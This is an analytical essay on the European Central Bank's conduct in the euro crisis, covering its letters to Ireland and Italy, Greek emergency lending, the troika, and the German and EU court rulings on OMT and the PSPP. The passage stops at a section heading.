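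On 15 October 2010 the ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, reminded the Irish finance minister, Brian Lenihan, that borrowing banks had to be solvent and have adequate collateral. Lenihan replied on 4 November that Ireland's spread was widening considerably. On 12 November Reuters reported that Ireland was discussing a rescue, and the government denied that official talks were under way. Whelan's *The ECB's Secret Letter to Ireland* reports that Lenihan later told the BBC that Trichet had written to him on 12 November advising him to enter a programme. None of the four letters that the ECB has since published has that date.

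On 18 November the Governing Council authorised more ELA. The next day, a Friday, Trichet (2010) told Lenihan that it would authorise further lending only if the Irish government committed itself in writing to four points:

1. Ireland would ask the Eurogroup for financial support.
2. The request would include a commitment to "decisive actions" on public finances, structural reforms and the banks, in agreement with the European Commission, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the ECB.
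3. Irish banks would receive the capital they needed, from the rescue loans and from the state's own cash reserves.
4. The government would guarantee the repayment of all ELA and immediately compensate the Central Bank of Ireland if a bank missed a payment.

Trichet wanted a response before markets opened the following week. On Sunday 21 November Lenihan replied that he fully understood the Governing Council's concerns, and the government announced it would seek a rescue. In December it agreed a programme that included €67.5 billion in loans from European partners and the IMF.

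An Irish parliamentary inquiry later concluded that Trichet had threatened to withdraw support and that his letter made the government's position "crystallise", according to The Irish Times' *Banking Inquiry Report analysis*. The letter probably affected when Ireland applied for a loan and its bargaining position more than whether it needed one. The government had almost lost access to the bond market, and the programme drew largely on the government's own recovery plan, published on 24 November.

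The demands for bank capital and a state guarantee follow fairly directly from the rules on central bank lending. New capital can make an insolvent bank solvent, and a guarantee protects the lender if the bank fails anyway. Demands for structural reforms have a much weaker basis in those rules, although a state with sounder finances is a better guarantor.

The ECB also opposed making the banks' senior bondholders, who rank ahead of other bondholders, share the losses. Michael Noonan, who became finance minister in March 2011, told the inquiry that the government dropped a plan to impose losses at Anglo Irish Bank after Trichet warned him that "a bomb will go off" in Dublin, according to TheJournal.ie. The ECB argued that imposing losses would have saved the state only €3–4 billion and endangered a €24 billion recapitalisation of its banks. In *Countries under Adjustment Programmes*, a study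 for the European Parliament, Gros (2015) accepted that nobody can determine whether the ECB was right about the markets. But he argued that if Ireland paid bondholders in full to keep the whole euro area stable, the other countries should have compensated it. No institution had both the task of weighing Ireland's costs against the benefit to the euro area and the money to compensate Ireland.

### Buying the bonds of five countries

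On 10 May 2010 the ECB (2010) announced the Securities Markets Programme, under which it would buy government and private bonds in markets it considered dysfunctional. It said the dysfunction was disrupting transmission, the process by which a change in its policy rate affects borrowing costs in each euro country. It bought government bonds only from investors, because the treaty forbids monetary financing. When making the decision, it also noted governments' promises to meet their budget targets.

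The ECB sterilised its bond purchases, meaning it withdrew as many reserves as they created. For every €1 billion of bonds it bought, it took €1 billion from banks in one-week deposits that paid interest. This kept the amount of money banks could freely use the same, so the ECB could say it had not loosened monetary policy for the euro area as a whole. Sterilisation did not undo the rise in bond prices, which was what mattered to the issuing governments.

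The bank ended the programme in September 2012. The ECB's *Details on securities holdings acquired under the Securities Markets Programme* lists the securities the bank still held at the end of that year.

| Issuer | Face value, € billion | Average remaining maturity, years |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 102.8 | 4.5 |
| Spain | 44.3 | 4.1 |
| Greece | 33.9 | 3.6 |
| Portugal | 22.8 | 3.9 |
| Ireland | 14.2 | 4.6 |
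| Total | 218.0 | 4.3 |

### The letter to Berlusconi

The bank held no Italian bonds under the programme until August 2011. On 4 August Italy's ten-year spread reached 3.89 percentage points, and the Governing Council discussed the Italian bond market. The next day Trichet and Mario Draghi, the governor of the Bank of Italy, who was about to succeed Trichet at the ECB, wrote to the prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi. The newspaper Corriere della Sera published the confidential letter on 29 September as *Trichet e Draghi* (2011).

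Trichet and Draghi called Italy's existing plans "important steps, but not sufficient". They wanted a deficit of 1 per cent in 2012 and a balanced budget in 2013, a year earlier than planned, mainly through spending cuts. They asked Italy to tighten pension rules, raise the retirement age for women in the private sector and, if necessary, cut public employees' pay. They also asked it to privatise local services on a large scale, move more wage bargaining to individual firms and review the rules on hiring and dismissal, along with unemployment insurance. They suggested abolishing or merging some layers of local government, such as the provinces.

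They also specified that the government should act by decree-law, an Italian instrument that takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament confirms it within 60 days, and that parliament should ratify the measures by the end of September. They wrote that a constitutional amendment to tighten the budget rules "would also be appropriate".

Trichet and Draghi's letter did not mention bond purchases, as ForexLive (2011) pointed out when it leaked. But on the evening of 5 August Berlusconi announced that Italy would balance its budget in 2013. Two days later the ECB (2011) welcomed Italy and Spain's new measures, called their swift implementation "essential" and said it would actively implement its bond programme "on the basis of the above assessments". It began buying Italian bonds the next day. The government issued a decree-law on 13 August, and parliament converted it into law on 14 September,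 within the deadline. Business Recorder's *Confidential ECB letter to Italy published in Italian press* reported that the government had immediately implemented most of the recommendations, while the BBC's *ECB told Italy to make budget cuts* noted that it had not introduced all of them.

Gros concludes that the ECB in effect tried to extract reforms in return for buying bonds, and the bank's own statement of 7 August makes this hard to deny. A defender could say that investors were selling because they doubted Italy's finances and growth, so the purchases would achieve little unless the government addressed those doubts. That is a reasonable argument for wanting a credible budget, but a much weaker one for letting a central bank choose how Italian employers should bargain over wages or whether Italy should keep its provinces.

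### Why Weber and Stark left

Two senior German central bankers objected to the purchases for a different reason. Axel Weber, president of the Bundesbank and a leading candidate to succeed Trichet, criticised the programme publicly as soon as it began. In February 2011 he announced that he would leave on 30 April, and the Bundesbank cited "personal reasons". Kirschbaum, in *Weber says European opposition reason he bowed out*, reported Weber's fuller explanation to Der Spiegel. He feared that an ECB president in the minority on key questions would damage the office's credibility, and he acknowledged that his positions had made him less acceptable to some governments.

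Jürgen Stark, the ECB's chief economist, resigned on 9 September 2011, a month after the Italian purchases began and almost three years before his term was due to end. He too gave personal reasons, according to the ECB's *Jürgen Stark resigns from his position* (2011). The same day, DW's *ECB bigwig quits* (2011) reported that Reuters sources attributed his departure to the bond purchases. In December Stark told a German magazine that he was leaving because he was dissatisfied with how the euro area had developed. In an interview quoted by The Local, he said that without the ban on monetary financing there would have been no currency union.

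Weber and Stark feared that the ECB was helping governments too much, while its Italian critics complained that it was telling a government what to do. The ECB would find it hard to satisfy both. Buying a government's bonds without conditions would relieve it of pressure from investors, which the ban on monetary financing is partly meant to preserve, but attaching conditions means taking a side in that country's politics.

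### Greek banks and the July referendum

Greece had relied on rescue loans since 2010. In January 2015 it elected a government under Alexis Tsipras that had promised to end the conditions attached to them. In February the ECB stopped accepting Greek government bonds in its regular lending, so Greek banks turned to emergency liquidity assistance (ELA). By 26 June the Governing Council had let the ceiling on ELA rise to about €89 billion.

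That night Tsipras called a referendum for 5 July on the lenders' latest terms. On 27 June the other euro countries' finance ministers refused to extend the rescue programme, which was due to expire three days later. On Sunday 28 June the Governing Council kept the ceiling at Friday's level and said it was ready to reconsider, as the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained at its current level* (2015) records.

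Greeks had been withdrawing their savings for months. The banks had to obtain the cash from the Bank of Greece, and under the frozen ceiling they could not borrow any more. The government therefore closed the banks from 29 June and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the lenders' terms.

The next day the Governing Council again left the ceiling unchanged. It also adjusted the haircuts on ELA collateral, according to the ECB's *ELA to Greek banks maintained* (2015), because much of that collateral depended on the finances of the Greek state. A haircut is the discount a lender applies to collateral. Raising it from 20 to 40 per cent would reduce what a bank can borrow against assets worth €100 from €80 to €60. On 13 July Tsipras accepted the outline of a third programme, with conditions at least as strict as those the voters had rejected. Three days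 later the ECB raised the ceiling by €900 million, and on 20 July the Greek banks reopened.

The collateral argument was stronger in Greece than in Ireland or Italy, because the state backing the collateral was about to lose its loans and miss a payment to the IMF. The Governing Council could also have cut the ceiling, which would probably have caused the banks to fail. But keeping the ceiling unchanged was not neutral while depositors were withdrawing their money. Greeks voted while their banks were shut, which did not produce the result the lenders wanted but very likely weakened Tsipras in the negotiations a week later.

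### Adviser to the lenders

The ECB also helped design the rescue programmes for Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus as part of the troika, with the Commission and the IMF. The Commission negotiated the conditions "in liaison with" the ECB, and the finance ministers approved them. The ECB therefore described its role as advisory. It quoted the Court of Justice's 2012 *Pringle* ruling that these duties gave the bank no power to make its own decisions.

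Gros accepts that the ECB had no formal vote, but argues that it took part in "decision-shaping". Its staff apparently attended most meetings with the governments, including those on subjects far from monetary policy. The bank usually justified this by saying that reforms help restore investors' confidence, which supports financial stability and so price stability. Gros calls this "mission creep", because the same reasoning would bring the regulation of Athens taxi drivers within the bank's remit. He also cites Merler, Pisani-Ferry and Wolff, who in 2012 collected anecdotal evidence that the ECB tended to favour larger budget cuts than the Commission or the IMF, but found no clear evidence of a conflict of interest.

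The difference between advice and a decision depends on whether the people receiving the advice examine it. A former president of the Eurogroup admitted to the European Parliament that the ministers had endorsed the troika's recommendations without considering the specific policies at length. If that is accurate, the unelected advisers settled much of the detail, and the ministers' responsibility for it was mainly formal.

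### Political instructions from a protected institution

Critics find Article 130 one-sided because it forbids governments to instruct the ECB but does not forbid the ECB to press governments. The treaty shields the bank from politics so that it can keep prices stable, but in Ireland and Italy the bank used its protected position to influence taxes, spending and labour law. In February 2011 Irish voters punished their government by taking away more than two thirds of its main party's seats, but they had no way to remove anyone at the ECB.

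Trichet defended the Irish letter by saying that the ECB could not remain the lender of last resort to "institutions that were clearly considered insolvent", as The Irish Times' *Banking Inquiry* quoted him. The rule is sound, because lending to an insolvent bank subsidises it and may lead to public losses. But the Governing Council had approved more ELA the day before he wrote, and national supervisors were formally responsible for assessing solvency. The rule left the ECB considerable room to choose when to apply it strictly.

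Draghi gave another answer when the ECB published the letter. "The decision to ask for a programme was the government's decision," he said, according to The Irish Times' *ECB says Irish policymakers to blame for economic crash*. That is formally correct, but a government that expects its banks to fail within days has little freedom to choose.

The better defence is that the bank could not avoid affecting the outcome. If it had cut off ELA without explanation, Irish banks would have collapsed. Lending without limit would have exposed the rest of the Eurosystem to losses that no parliament had approved, and leaving Italy to the market could have forced a much larger country to seek a rescue. This is a good reason for the ECB to state the terms on which it would lend, but it does not explain why the bank needed to write a reform programme, or to do so in secret. The ECB was more open in Cyprus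 in March 2013, when it announced that it would allow ELA after 25 March only if a rescue programme was in place. Parliament there had just rejected a first draft, so publicity did not weaken the pressure, but it did let Cypriots see that the pressure came from the ECB.

### What the Parliament and the Ombudsman concluded

The European Parliament investigated the troika and adopted its findings in a non-binding resolution in March 2014, by 448 votes to 140, with 27 abstentions. The *Enquiry report on the role and operations of the Troika* (European Parliament, 2014) accepted that the rescues had prevented disorderly defaults and that the finance ministers bore the political responsibility. But it saw a potential conflict of interest between the ECB's roles as adviser to and creditor of the same countries. It found that the bank had used its leverage over decision-makers on Greek debt restructuring,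 Cypriot emergency lending and Irish senior bondholders. It also criticised the bank's concept of solvency as opaque and unpredictable, and noted that the treaties do not provide for the ECB to take part in decisions on budgets and structural policy. It recommended that in future rescues the bank attend negotiations as a "silent observer" that could still raise strong concerns with the Commission.

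The Parliament had also asked the ECB whether it had sent governments letters demanding reforms in exchange for support. The ECB neither confirmed nor denied that such letters existed, replying that it decided monetary policy in full independence and communicated with governments "both publicly and in private".

Gavin Sheridan, an Irish journalist, had requested the Irish letter in December 2011. After the ECB refused, he complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, read the letter and concluded in March 2014 that the bank had been right to withhold it in 2012, to protect Ireland's financial stability, but no longer had a convincing reason to do so. She could not order its release (*EU Ombudsman Says ECB Being Too Secretive*, 2014), and the Governing Council refused again. The bank published the letter on 6 November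 2014. In *Follow-up to European Ombudsman's proposal for a friendly solution*, Draghi (2014) attributed the change to Ireland's recovery and the completion of a review of its banks. O'Reilly welcomed the decision but said the bank should have released the letter much earlier.

In a similar earlier case, the European Ombudsman inspected the files and accepted the bank's refusal to release its August 2011 letter to Spain. With the ECB president's consent, he told the complainant, a Spanish lawyer, that the bank had not suggested amending Spain's constitution. Both inquiries concerned access to the letters, so neither Ombudsman ruled on whether the ECB should have sent them.

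## The 2012 promise to buy bonds and the Gauweiler case

In 2011 the ECB bought Italian bonds after telling Italy's government in a confidential letter what to reform. A year later it published its conditions in advance. On 26 July 2012, when Spain and Italy were paying far more to borrow than Germany, Draghi told investors in London that the ECB was ready to do "whatever it takes to preserve the euro". On 6 September the Governing Council announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a promise to buy the bonds of euro countries that accepted a rescue programme. The ECB has never bought bonds under OMT, but the promise sharply reduced Italian and Spanish borrowing costs. It also led to the Gauweiler case, in which the German Constitutional Court referred questions to the Court of Justice for the first time.

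### What the ECB promised

The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) required a country to have a programme with the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro governments' permanent rescue fund, or with its temporary predecessor before the ECB would buy its bonds. This could be a full reform programme or a precautionary credit line with conditions, as long as it allowed the fund to buy bonds directly from the government. The ECB would stop buying if the country broke the conditions. Compliance did not guarantee purchases, because the Governing Council would decide "in full discretion" whether monetary policy justified them.

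The ECB would mainly buy bonds with one to three years left to run, and it set no limit in advance on the amount. It would sterilise the purchases, as it had under its earlier bond programme, which it now ended.

The ECB also accepted the same treatment as other creditors if a government could not repay in full. Suppose a government owes €100 billion and can repay only €60 billion. If the ECB holds €40 billion of the bonds and is repaid first, private investors holding the rest recover €20 billion, a third of what they are owed. With equal treatment, everyone recovers 60 per cent. A central bank that ranked first could therefore deter private investors by buying bonds.

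### How an unused promise lowered spreads

An investor who fears that Italy will leave the euro wants compensation for the risk of being repaid in a weaker currency. Let p be the probability that Italy leaves within a year, d the share of the bond's value that the investor would then lose, and r the return on a safe bond. An investor who cares only about the average return will demand a yield y such that

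1 + y = (1 + r) / (1 − pd)

If r is 1 per cent, d is 30 per cent and p is 5 per cent, the yield is about 2.5 per cent; if p rises to 10 per cent, it is about 4.1 per cent. Higher yields make the debt harder to bear, which makes an exit more likely and pushes yields up again, so fear of an exit can help cause one. A buyer that can create unlimited euros can break this cycle. Once investors believe it will buy the bonds, they have less reason to fear that others will panic, and yields fall before it has spent anything.

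In *The Financial and Macroeconomic Effects of the OMT Announcements*, Altavilla, Giannone and Lenza (2016) used high-frequency market data to estimate that the announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about 2 percentage points and left German and French ones unchanged. A government borrowing €100 billion at that maturity would save about €2 billion a year. The estimate comes from the ECB's own research, since the bank had published the study earlier as a working paper.

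### The ECB and the Bundesbank in court

The ECB justified OMT by its effect on transmission, the process by which changes in the ECB's interest rate reach households and firms. Government bond yields influence what households and firms in the same country pay to borrow. Local banks also hold many of these bonds, so a fall in bond prices makes it harder for the banks to borrow. If the ECB cuts its rate by half a point while fear of a euro break-up raises Spanish banks' borrowing costs by a full point, Spanish firms may pay more to borrow after the cut than before.

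According to the Federal Constitutional Court's order of January 2014, the ECB told the judges that part of the spreads came from unfounded fears that countries would leave the euro, and that it wanted to remove only that part. About €524 billion of Spanish, Italian, Irish and Portuguese bonds were eligible in December 2012. The ECB said it did not intend to buy them all, but for tactical reasons it would not publish the amount it planned to buy.

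The Bundesbank is part of the Eurosystem, but it argued against OMT in the same proceedings. It doubted that transmission was disrupted and said that nobody could divide a spread into justified and irrational parts. If investors could always sell to the Eurosystem, governments would no longer have to borrow on the market's terms. Losses on the bonds would reach the German budget just as losses at the ESM would, but without parliamentary control. The Bundesbank also argued that OMT was not really about monetary policy, because the ECB would stop buying a country's bonds if the country broke its reform conditions, even if transmission there was still disrupted.

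That last objection is difficult to answer. The ECB had a good reason for the condition, because a government sure of cheap credit might give up on reform. But the condition meant that the bank would sometimes put budget discipline ahead of its aim of repairing the transmission of monetary policy.

Later evidence on the spreads partly supports both sides. *ECB policies involving government bond purchases*, by Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, examined the fall in Italian, Spanish and Portuguese yields after the announcements of OMT and the earlier bond programme. It compared several kinds of bond, including government bonds in dollars, which a country cannot convert into a new national currency by leaving the euro. It attributed 13 per cent of the fall to reduced fear of an exit, 37 per cent to lower default risk and 50 per cent to reduced market segmentation, which arises when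 too few investors can or will hold a country's bonds. The fear of a break-up was therefore real, but it seems to have been a fairly small part of the problem. The ECB could reply that a market with too few buyers also disrupts transmission, though it did not stress this argument in court.

### From the complaints to the 2014 reference

The complaints came from both the right and the left. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag, filed one, and so did a group of 11,693 citizens whose lawyers included a former Social Democratic justice minister. The parliamentary group of Die Linke, a left-wing party, brought its own application. According to *Rebels without a cause*, Mayer's 2014 analysis, the dispute was originally part of a case against the treaty that set up the ESM. The ECB announced OMT a week before the German judges let that treaty go ahead, and the judges later dealt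 with OMT separately.

A German court has no jurisdiction over the ECB. The complainants therefore argued that the government and the Bundestag had a duty to oppose OMT, and that the Bundesbank must not take part in it. The ECB submitted a statement but was not a party to the case.

In 2010 the German Constitutional Court narrowed the power of ultra vires review it had claimed in 1993. It would first give the Court of Justice a chance to rule, and act only against a manifest breach that significantly shifted power from the member states to the EU. On 14 January 2014 it used this procedure for the first time, voting six to two to refer the Gauweiler case to the Court of Justice.

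The majority read the bank's mandate narrowly because the 1993 judgment had accepted an independent ECB only for monetary policy. The judges thought OMT was probably economic policy, which the treaties leave to the member states. Its immediate aim was to reduce spreads, which the treaties intend as market discipline. It would help only selected countries, whereas an interest rate applies to the whole euro area. The purchases would do much the same as ESM assistance without its parliamentary control, and might bypass the stricter rules the ESM follows when it buys bonds from investors.

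The judges also rejected the transmission argument, even assuming its economics were sound. A government in financial trouble almost always weakens its country's banks, which disrupts transmission. If disruption were enough to justify purchases, the ECB could buy a government's bonds whenever that government's credit deteriorated, and little would remain of the ban on monetary financing. This is probably the majority's best argument, because it shows that the ECB's reasoning does not itself limit bond purchases, so the limit has to come from somewhere else.

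The court indicated that it could accept a restricted version of OMT, and it did not ask for outright annulment. Under the restricted version, the ECB would not undermine the rescue programmes, take part in a debt cut or buy unlimited amounts of bonds, and it would interfere with market prices as little as possible.

### Why two judges dissented

Judges Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff and Michael Gerhardt would have dismissed the case without examining OMT.

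Lübbe-Wolff argued that no legal rule determined how the Bundestag or the government should respond if the ECB exceeded its powers. They could express disapproval, sue, negotiate or even leave the euro, and the choice was political. In her view, a court should show more restraint when its ruling has greater consequences and the law is vaguer. She called it "an anomaly of questionable democratic character" for a few independent German judges to make a decision with incalculable consequences for the whole euro area.

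Gerhardt objected that the majority had turned the right to vote into something close to a general right to have the law enforced. He also doubted that any breach was manifest, since monetary and economic policy cannot be strictly separated. Beukers, in *The Bundesverfassungsgericht Preliminary Reference on the OMT Program*, likewise saw arguments both for and against the legality of OMT. Above all, Gerhardt thought that Germany's democratic process had already dealt with the matter. The Bundestag had heard Draghi, followed an intensive public debate and decided not to oppose OMT. Gerhardt considered this a policy choice by the majority, and he did not think some voters' dislike of it made it a democratic failure.

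### Monetary or economic policy

Several governments told the Court of Justice that it should not answer the German questions. Italy argued that the German court did not regard the answer as binding. The judges replied that their rulings bind the court that asks, and went on to consider the substance. In January 2015 their adviser, Advocate General Cruz Villalón, had found OMT compatible with the treaty in principle if the ECB met certain conditions in carrying it out, according to a Court of Justice press release. The judges reached a similar conclusion on 16 June.

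In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a test from its 2012 *Pringle* ruling on the ESM. Judges decide whether a measure is monetary policy by looking mainly at its objectives and then at its instruments. The court found that OMT aimed to repair the transmission of monetary policy and keep that policy uniform across the euro area, both of which helped the ECB maintain price stability. OMT worked by buying securities, which the Statute allows, and it could target certain countries because the disruption came from their bonds. OMT still counted as monetary policy despite its indirect effects on economic policy and its link to ESM programmes. That link kept the ECB from working against the reforms that governments had agreed to.

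Under this test, buying a Spanish bond from a pension fund is economic policy if the ESM does it and monetary policy if the ECB does. The judges accepted this because the ESM's aim is to keep the euro area stable, while the ECB's is to keep prices stable. In a crisis the two aims are hard to tell apart. *Outright Monetary Transactions and the stability mandate of the ECB*, Borger's 2016 note on the case, describes how the debt crisis meant that a currency designed for price stability had to serve financial stability too.

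The test also relies heavily on the ECB's own declared aim. This gives the bank a good deal of freedom but also limits it, since it must stop buying bonds once monetary policy transmission works again.

A monetary measure must also be proportionate. The Court of Justice gave the ECB broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors. It accepted the ECB's explanation of the spreads and found OMT suitable because the promise was likely to reduce excessive yields. It also found that OMT went no further than necessary, since few bonds were eligible and the ECB had bought none in more than two years. The judgment contains only one sentence on whether the side effects were excessive. That sentence states that the ECB had weighed the interests involved, but does not describe the interests of savers, taxpayers or anybody else.

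### When buying bonds on the market evades Article 123

The Court of Justice held that the ECB may buy government bonds from investors, but not in a way that has the same effect as buying them directly from governments or that weakens governments' incentive to keep their budgets sound.

Buying bonds from investors would have the same effect as buying them directly from a government if the investors could act as intermediaries. Suppose a government sells €1 billion of new bonds to a group of banks on Monday, and the banks know that the ECB will buy them at a good price on Thursday. The banks then run almost no risk, and the money in effect comes from the ECB. The ECB told the court that, to prevent this, it would wait for a minimum period after each issue and would not announce purchases or their volume beforehand. The judges treated these safeguards as necessary for any use of OMT.

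In finding that the programme would not weaken budget discipline, the judges relied mostly on the reform conditions. They also noted that the ECB would buy bonds only from governments able to borrow on the market, that it would stop once transmission was restored, and that it could sell its bonds at any time. A government therefore could not count on continued purchases when planning its budget. The judges did not object to the possibility of losses, because a central bank inevitably takes risks when it buys assets.

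These safeguards are in some tension with the way OMT worked. Spreads fell because investors believed that the ECB would buy bonds, while the safeguards require investors to be unsure. The two are partly compatible, because an investor may be confident that the ECB will stop a panic without knowing whether it will buy a particular bond next week, or at what price. But the more credible the general promise is, the less the uncertainty about details will discipline a government.

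### The German court accepts, with a list of conditions

On 21 June 2016 the German Federal Constitutional Court rejected the complaints. Its *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016) reports "serious objections" to the Court of Justice's ruling. In the German judges' view, the Court of Justice had accepted the ECB's factual claims without testing them and had relied too much on the bank's declared aims. It had also not answered their main point, that a body with less democratic legitimacy needs particularly strict review. They nevertheless found that OMT, as limited by the Court of Justice, did not manifestly exceed the ECB's powers.

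They then listed the conditions under which the Bundesbank could take part. They presented the list as what the Court of Justice had already required, but it is stricter on several points, including the volume of purchases and how long the ECB may hold the bonds.

| Issue | German court's concern, 2014 | Court of Justice, 2015 | German court's condition, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No limit set in advance | No advance limit needed, because few bonds are eligible | Limited from the outset |
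| Time between issue and purchase | No minimum period | Minimum period | Minimum period, fixed from the outset |
| Announcements | Promise encourages investors to buy new bonds | No advance notice of purchases or volume | Purchases not announced |
| Holding bonds until they mature | Possible for every bond | Allowed if the aims require it | Only in exceptional cases |
| Risky borrowers | No minimum credit rating | Only countries with access to the bond market | Only countries with access to the bond market |
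| Debt cut | ECB treated like other creditors | An unavoidable risk of buying bonds | None |
| Ending the programme | Not among the questions | Purchases stop once the aims are met | Purchases stop and the bonds are sold once no longer needed |

The government and the Bundestag also had to monitor any use of OMT for risks to the federal budget. In the IMFS's *More distance of the Federal Constitutional Court to the ECJ's reasoning* (2016), the economist Volker Wieland noted that the judges could impose these restrictions only on German institutions. He wished they had kept more distance from the Court of Justice's reasoning. In *German Federal Constitutional Court makes right decision on Draghis OMT programme* (2016), Gropp welcomed the judgment and thought the limited supply of short-term bonds and the need for an ESM programme restricted the risk to taxpayers.

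### How closely judges should examine the ECB

By 2016 the two courts had come fairly close to agreeing on what form OMT could take. They still disagreed on how far judges should trust the ECB's account of what it was doing.

The Court of Justice justified its deference by pointing out that monetary policy is usually controversial. A respectable economic argument against the ECB is not enough to establish a manifest error, and judges can only require the bank to use its expertise "with all care and accuracy". A court that chose the better economic theory would be making monetary policy itself, with less knowledge than the central bank. Its mistakes could also do harm, since striking down OMT in 2014 might have brought back the panic that the announcement had ended.

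The German court answered that the ECB differs from most expert bodies. No parliament can correct the ECB by amending its law, so a lenient court comes close to letting the bank decide how far its own mandate extends. This is a strong argument for checking the limits of the mandate carefully.

It is a weaker argument for what the German judges did in 2014. They called the Bundesbank's analysis of spreads "convincing" and based much of their reasoning on it. In effect they preferred one independent central bank's economic view to another's. Lübbe-Wolff pointed out that judges have no electorate either. De Boer and van 't Klooster similarly conclude from the dispute as a whole that, when the mandate gives no clear guidance, a court cannot remedy the lack of democratic authorisation by deferring, and if it intervenes, it makes the choice itself without any better authority.

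Judges can still examine a central bank's reasons without choosing its policy. The Court of Justice held that when an institution has broad discretion, its duties to examine the facts impartially and explain its decision become especially important. The court could have used this rule to ask how the ECB told an unjustified spread from a justified one, what evidence would make it stop buying, and whose interests it had weighed. Instead, the court accepted a press release, draft legal acts and the bank's explanations in court as sufficient, which was rather little justification for a promise covering up to half a trillion euros of bonds.

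The claim that no other check existed is also too strong for OMT. A country could qualify only through an ESM programme, and Germany could not agree to one without the Bundestag's approval. The reform conditions made OMT look more like economic policy, but they also let elected politicians prevent purchases by refusing a programme. Politicians could not make the ECB buy bonds or set the amount. The ECB's much larger bond purchases from 2015, which led to the Weiss ruling, did not depend on a rescue programme, so no parliament had a comparable vote on them.

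## The 2020 PSPP judgment: what the German court decided and why

The Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), which began in March 2015, was the ECB's first programme for buying government bonds from across the euro area. By November 2019 the Eurosystem had bought almost €2.1 trillion of securities under it. The Court of Justice upheld the programme in its *Weiss* ruling of December 2018, but on 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to follow that ruling and held that both the Court of Justice and the ECB had acted ultra vires (beyond their legal powers). The German court had claimed the power to make such a finding in 1993 but had never before used it against an EU institution.

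### How the programme worked

At the end of 2014, prices in the euro area were falling by 0.2 per cent a year, while the ECB aimed for inflation below, but close to, 2 per cent. A lasting fall in prices makes debts harder to repay and gives people a reason to put off spending. The ECB's interest rates were already about as low as they could go, and its purchases of private assets had not done enough to raise inflation.

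The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) quotes the decision that set up the PSPP, in which the ECB explained its reasoning. The ECB expected that buying government bonds would lead banks to lend more and would lower borrowing costs for firms and households, which would then spend and invest more. It had sterilised its purchases under its 2010 programme, but it did not sterilise these because it wanted to increase the amount of money in the economy.

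The figures below come from the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020). They cover all the ECB's asset purchases, of which the PSPP made up more than four fifths.

| Period | Average monthly purchases, € billion |
|---|---|
| March 2015 to March 2016 | 60 |
| April 2016 to March 2017 | 80 |
| April to December 2017 | 60 |
| January to September 2018 | 30 |
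| October to December 2018 | 15 |
| January to October 2019 | Only replacement of maturing bonds |
| From November 2019 | 20 |

The Eurosystem divided the purchases according to each country's size rather than its needs. From April 2016 the ECB made 10 per cent of the purchases, and the national central banks made the other 90 per cent in proportion to their shares in the ECB's capital. The Bundesbank had the largest share, 26.4 per cent in 2019. Each national central bank bought its own country's public debt, apart from some bonds of international bodies such as development banks. A government could not increase its share of the purchases by borrowing more, and German bonds made up the largest share although Germany could already borrow very cheaply.

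The Eurosystem could hold at most 33 per cent of any one government bond issue, and 33 per cent of a government's outstanding bonds. A larger holding might have let it block a creditors' vote on reducing that government's debt. Bonds needed at least the lowest investment-grade credit rating, except those of countries in a rescue programme. After each new issue, the central banks had to wait through a "blackout period" before buying, and the ECB kept its length secret.

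The central banks shared the risk of loss on only €20 of every €100 of purchases. The ECB made €10 of these purchases, and the national central banks spent the other €10 on bonds of international bodies. The national central banks spent the remaining €80 on their own countries' debt, and each bore the risk on its own purchases. If Italy defaulted, the Bank of Italy would bear the loss on the Italian bonds it held, and the other central banks would share only the loss on the Italian bonds that the ECB held.

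### The *Weiss* ruling of December 2018

Four groups of complainants challenged the PSPP before the German Constitutional Court. The industrialist Heinrich Weiss led one, and the economist Bernd Lucke, a founder of the right-wing party AfD, led another with more than 1,700 members. The others were Peter Gauweiler, who had already challenged the OMT programme, and a group around Johann Heinrich von Stein. In July 2017 the judges suspended the case and sent five questions to the Court of Justice, including whether the PSPP amounted to monetary financing and whether its economic effects took it outside the ECB's mandate.

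The Court of Justice first decided whether the PSPP was monetary policy. As in the Gauweiler case, it looked mainly at the programme's aim and then at its instrument. The aim was to raise inflation to the ECB's target, and the Court found no manifest error in the choice of that target. The instrument was the purchase of securities, which the Statute permits.

The German judges had suggested that an effect is not "indirect" if the ECB foresees it with certainty and accepts it. The Court of Justice disagreed, reasoning that monetary policy always affects what banks, firms and governments pay to borrow, and that the ECB cannot raise inflation without affecting the economy. If the ECB could not adopt any measure with foreseeable economic effects, it might be unable to do its job when prices were falling.

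The court then examined proportionality. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018), its press release on the ruling, summarises the result in three findings:

1. The ECB made no manifest error in judging that bond purchases could help raise inflation. It had relied on studies and on the practice of other central banks.
2. The programme did not manifestly go beyond what was necessary. Interest rates were at their lower bound, and a smaller or shorter programme did not seem likely to work as well or as fast. The purchases were also temporary, limited in volume and spread over the whole euro area.
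3. The ECB had weighed the interests involved, so as to prevent disadvantages manifestly out of proportion to its aim.

On the third point, the ruling discusses only possible losses for the central banks and how the credit rules, the purchase limits and the lack of general loss-sharing reduced that risk. It does not discuss savers, tenants or house buyers.

### How a voter could challenge the ECB in a German court

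The German Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints aimed directly at the ECB, the Court of Justice and the Bundesbank. It admitted the complaints of the Weiss, Lucke and Gauweiler groups because they also accused the government and the Bundestag of doing nothing about the PSPP.

The court bases this route on its 1993 reading of the right to vote. It holds that the government and the Bundestag must monitor whether EU bodies stay within their powers, and must act if a breach is manifest and shifts power significantly away from the member states. A voter can complain to the court if the government or the Bundestag fails to do so.

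The court held a two-day hearing in July 2019. The ECB's president had answered the judges' questions in writing, but the bank chose not to attend. The judges heard two Bundesbank officials, two German economics professors, representatives of the German banking and insurance associations, the head of Germany's debt management agency, and economists from three German banks.

### Why the judges called the *Weiss* review "not comprehensible"

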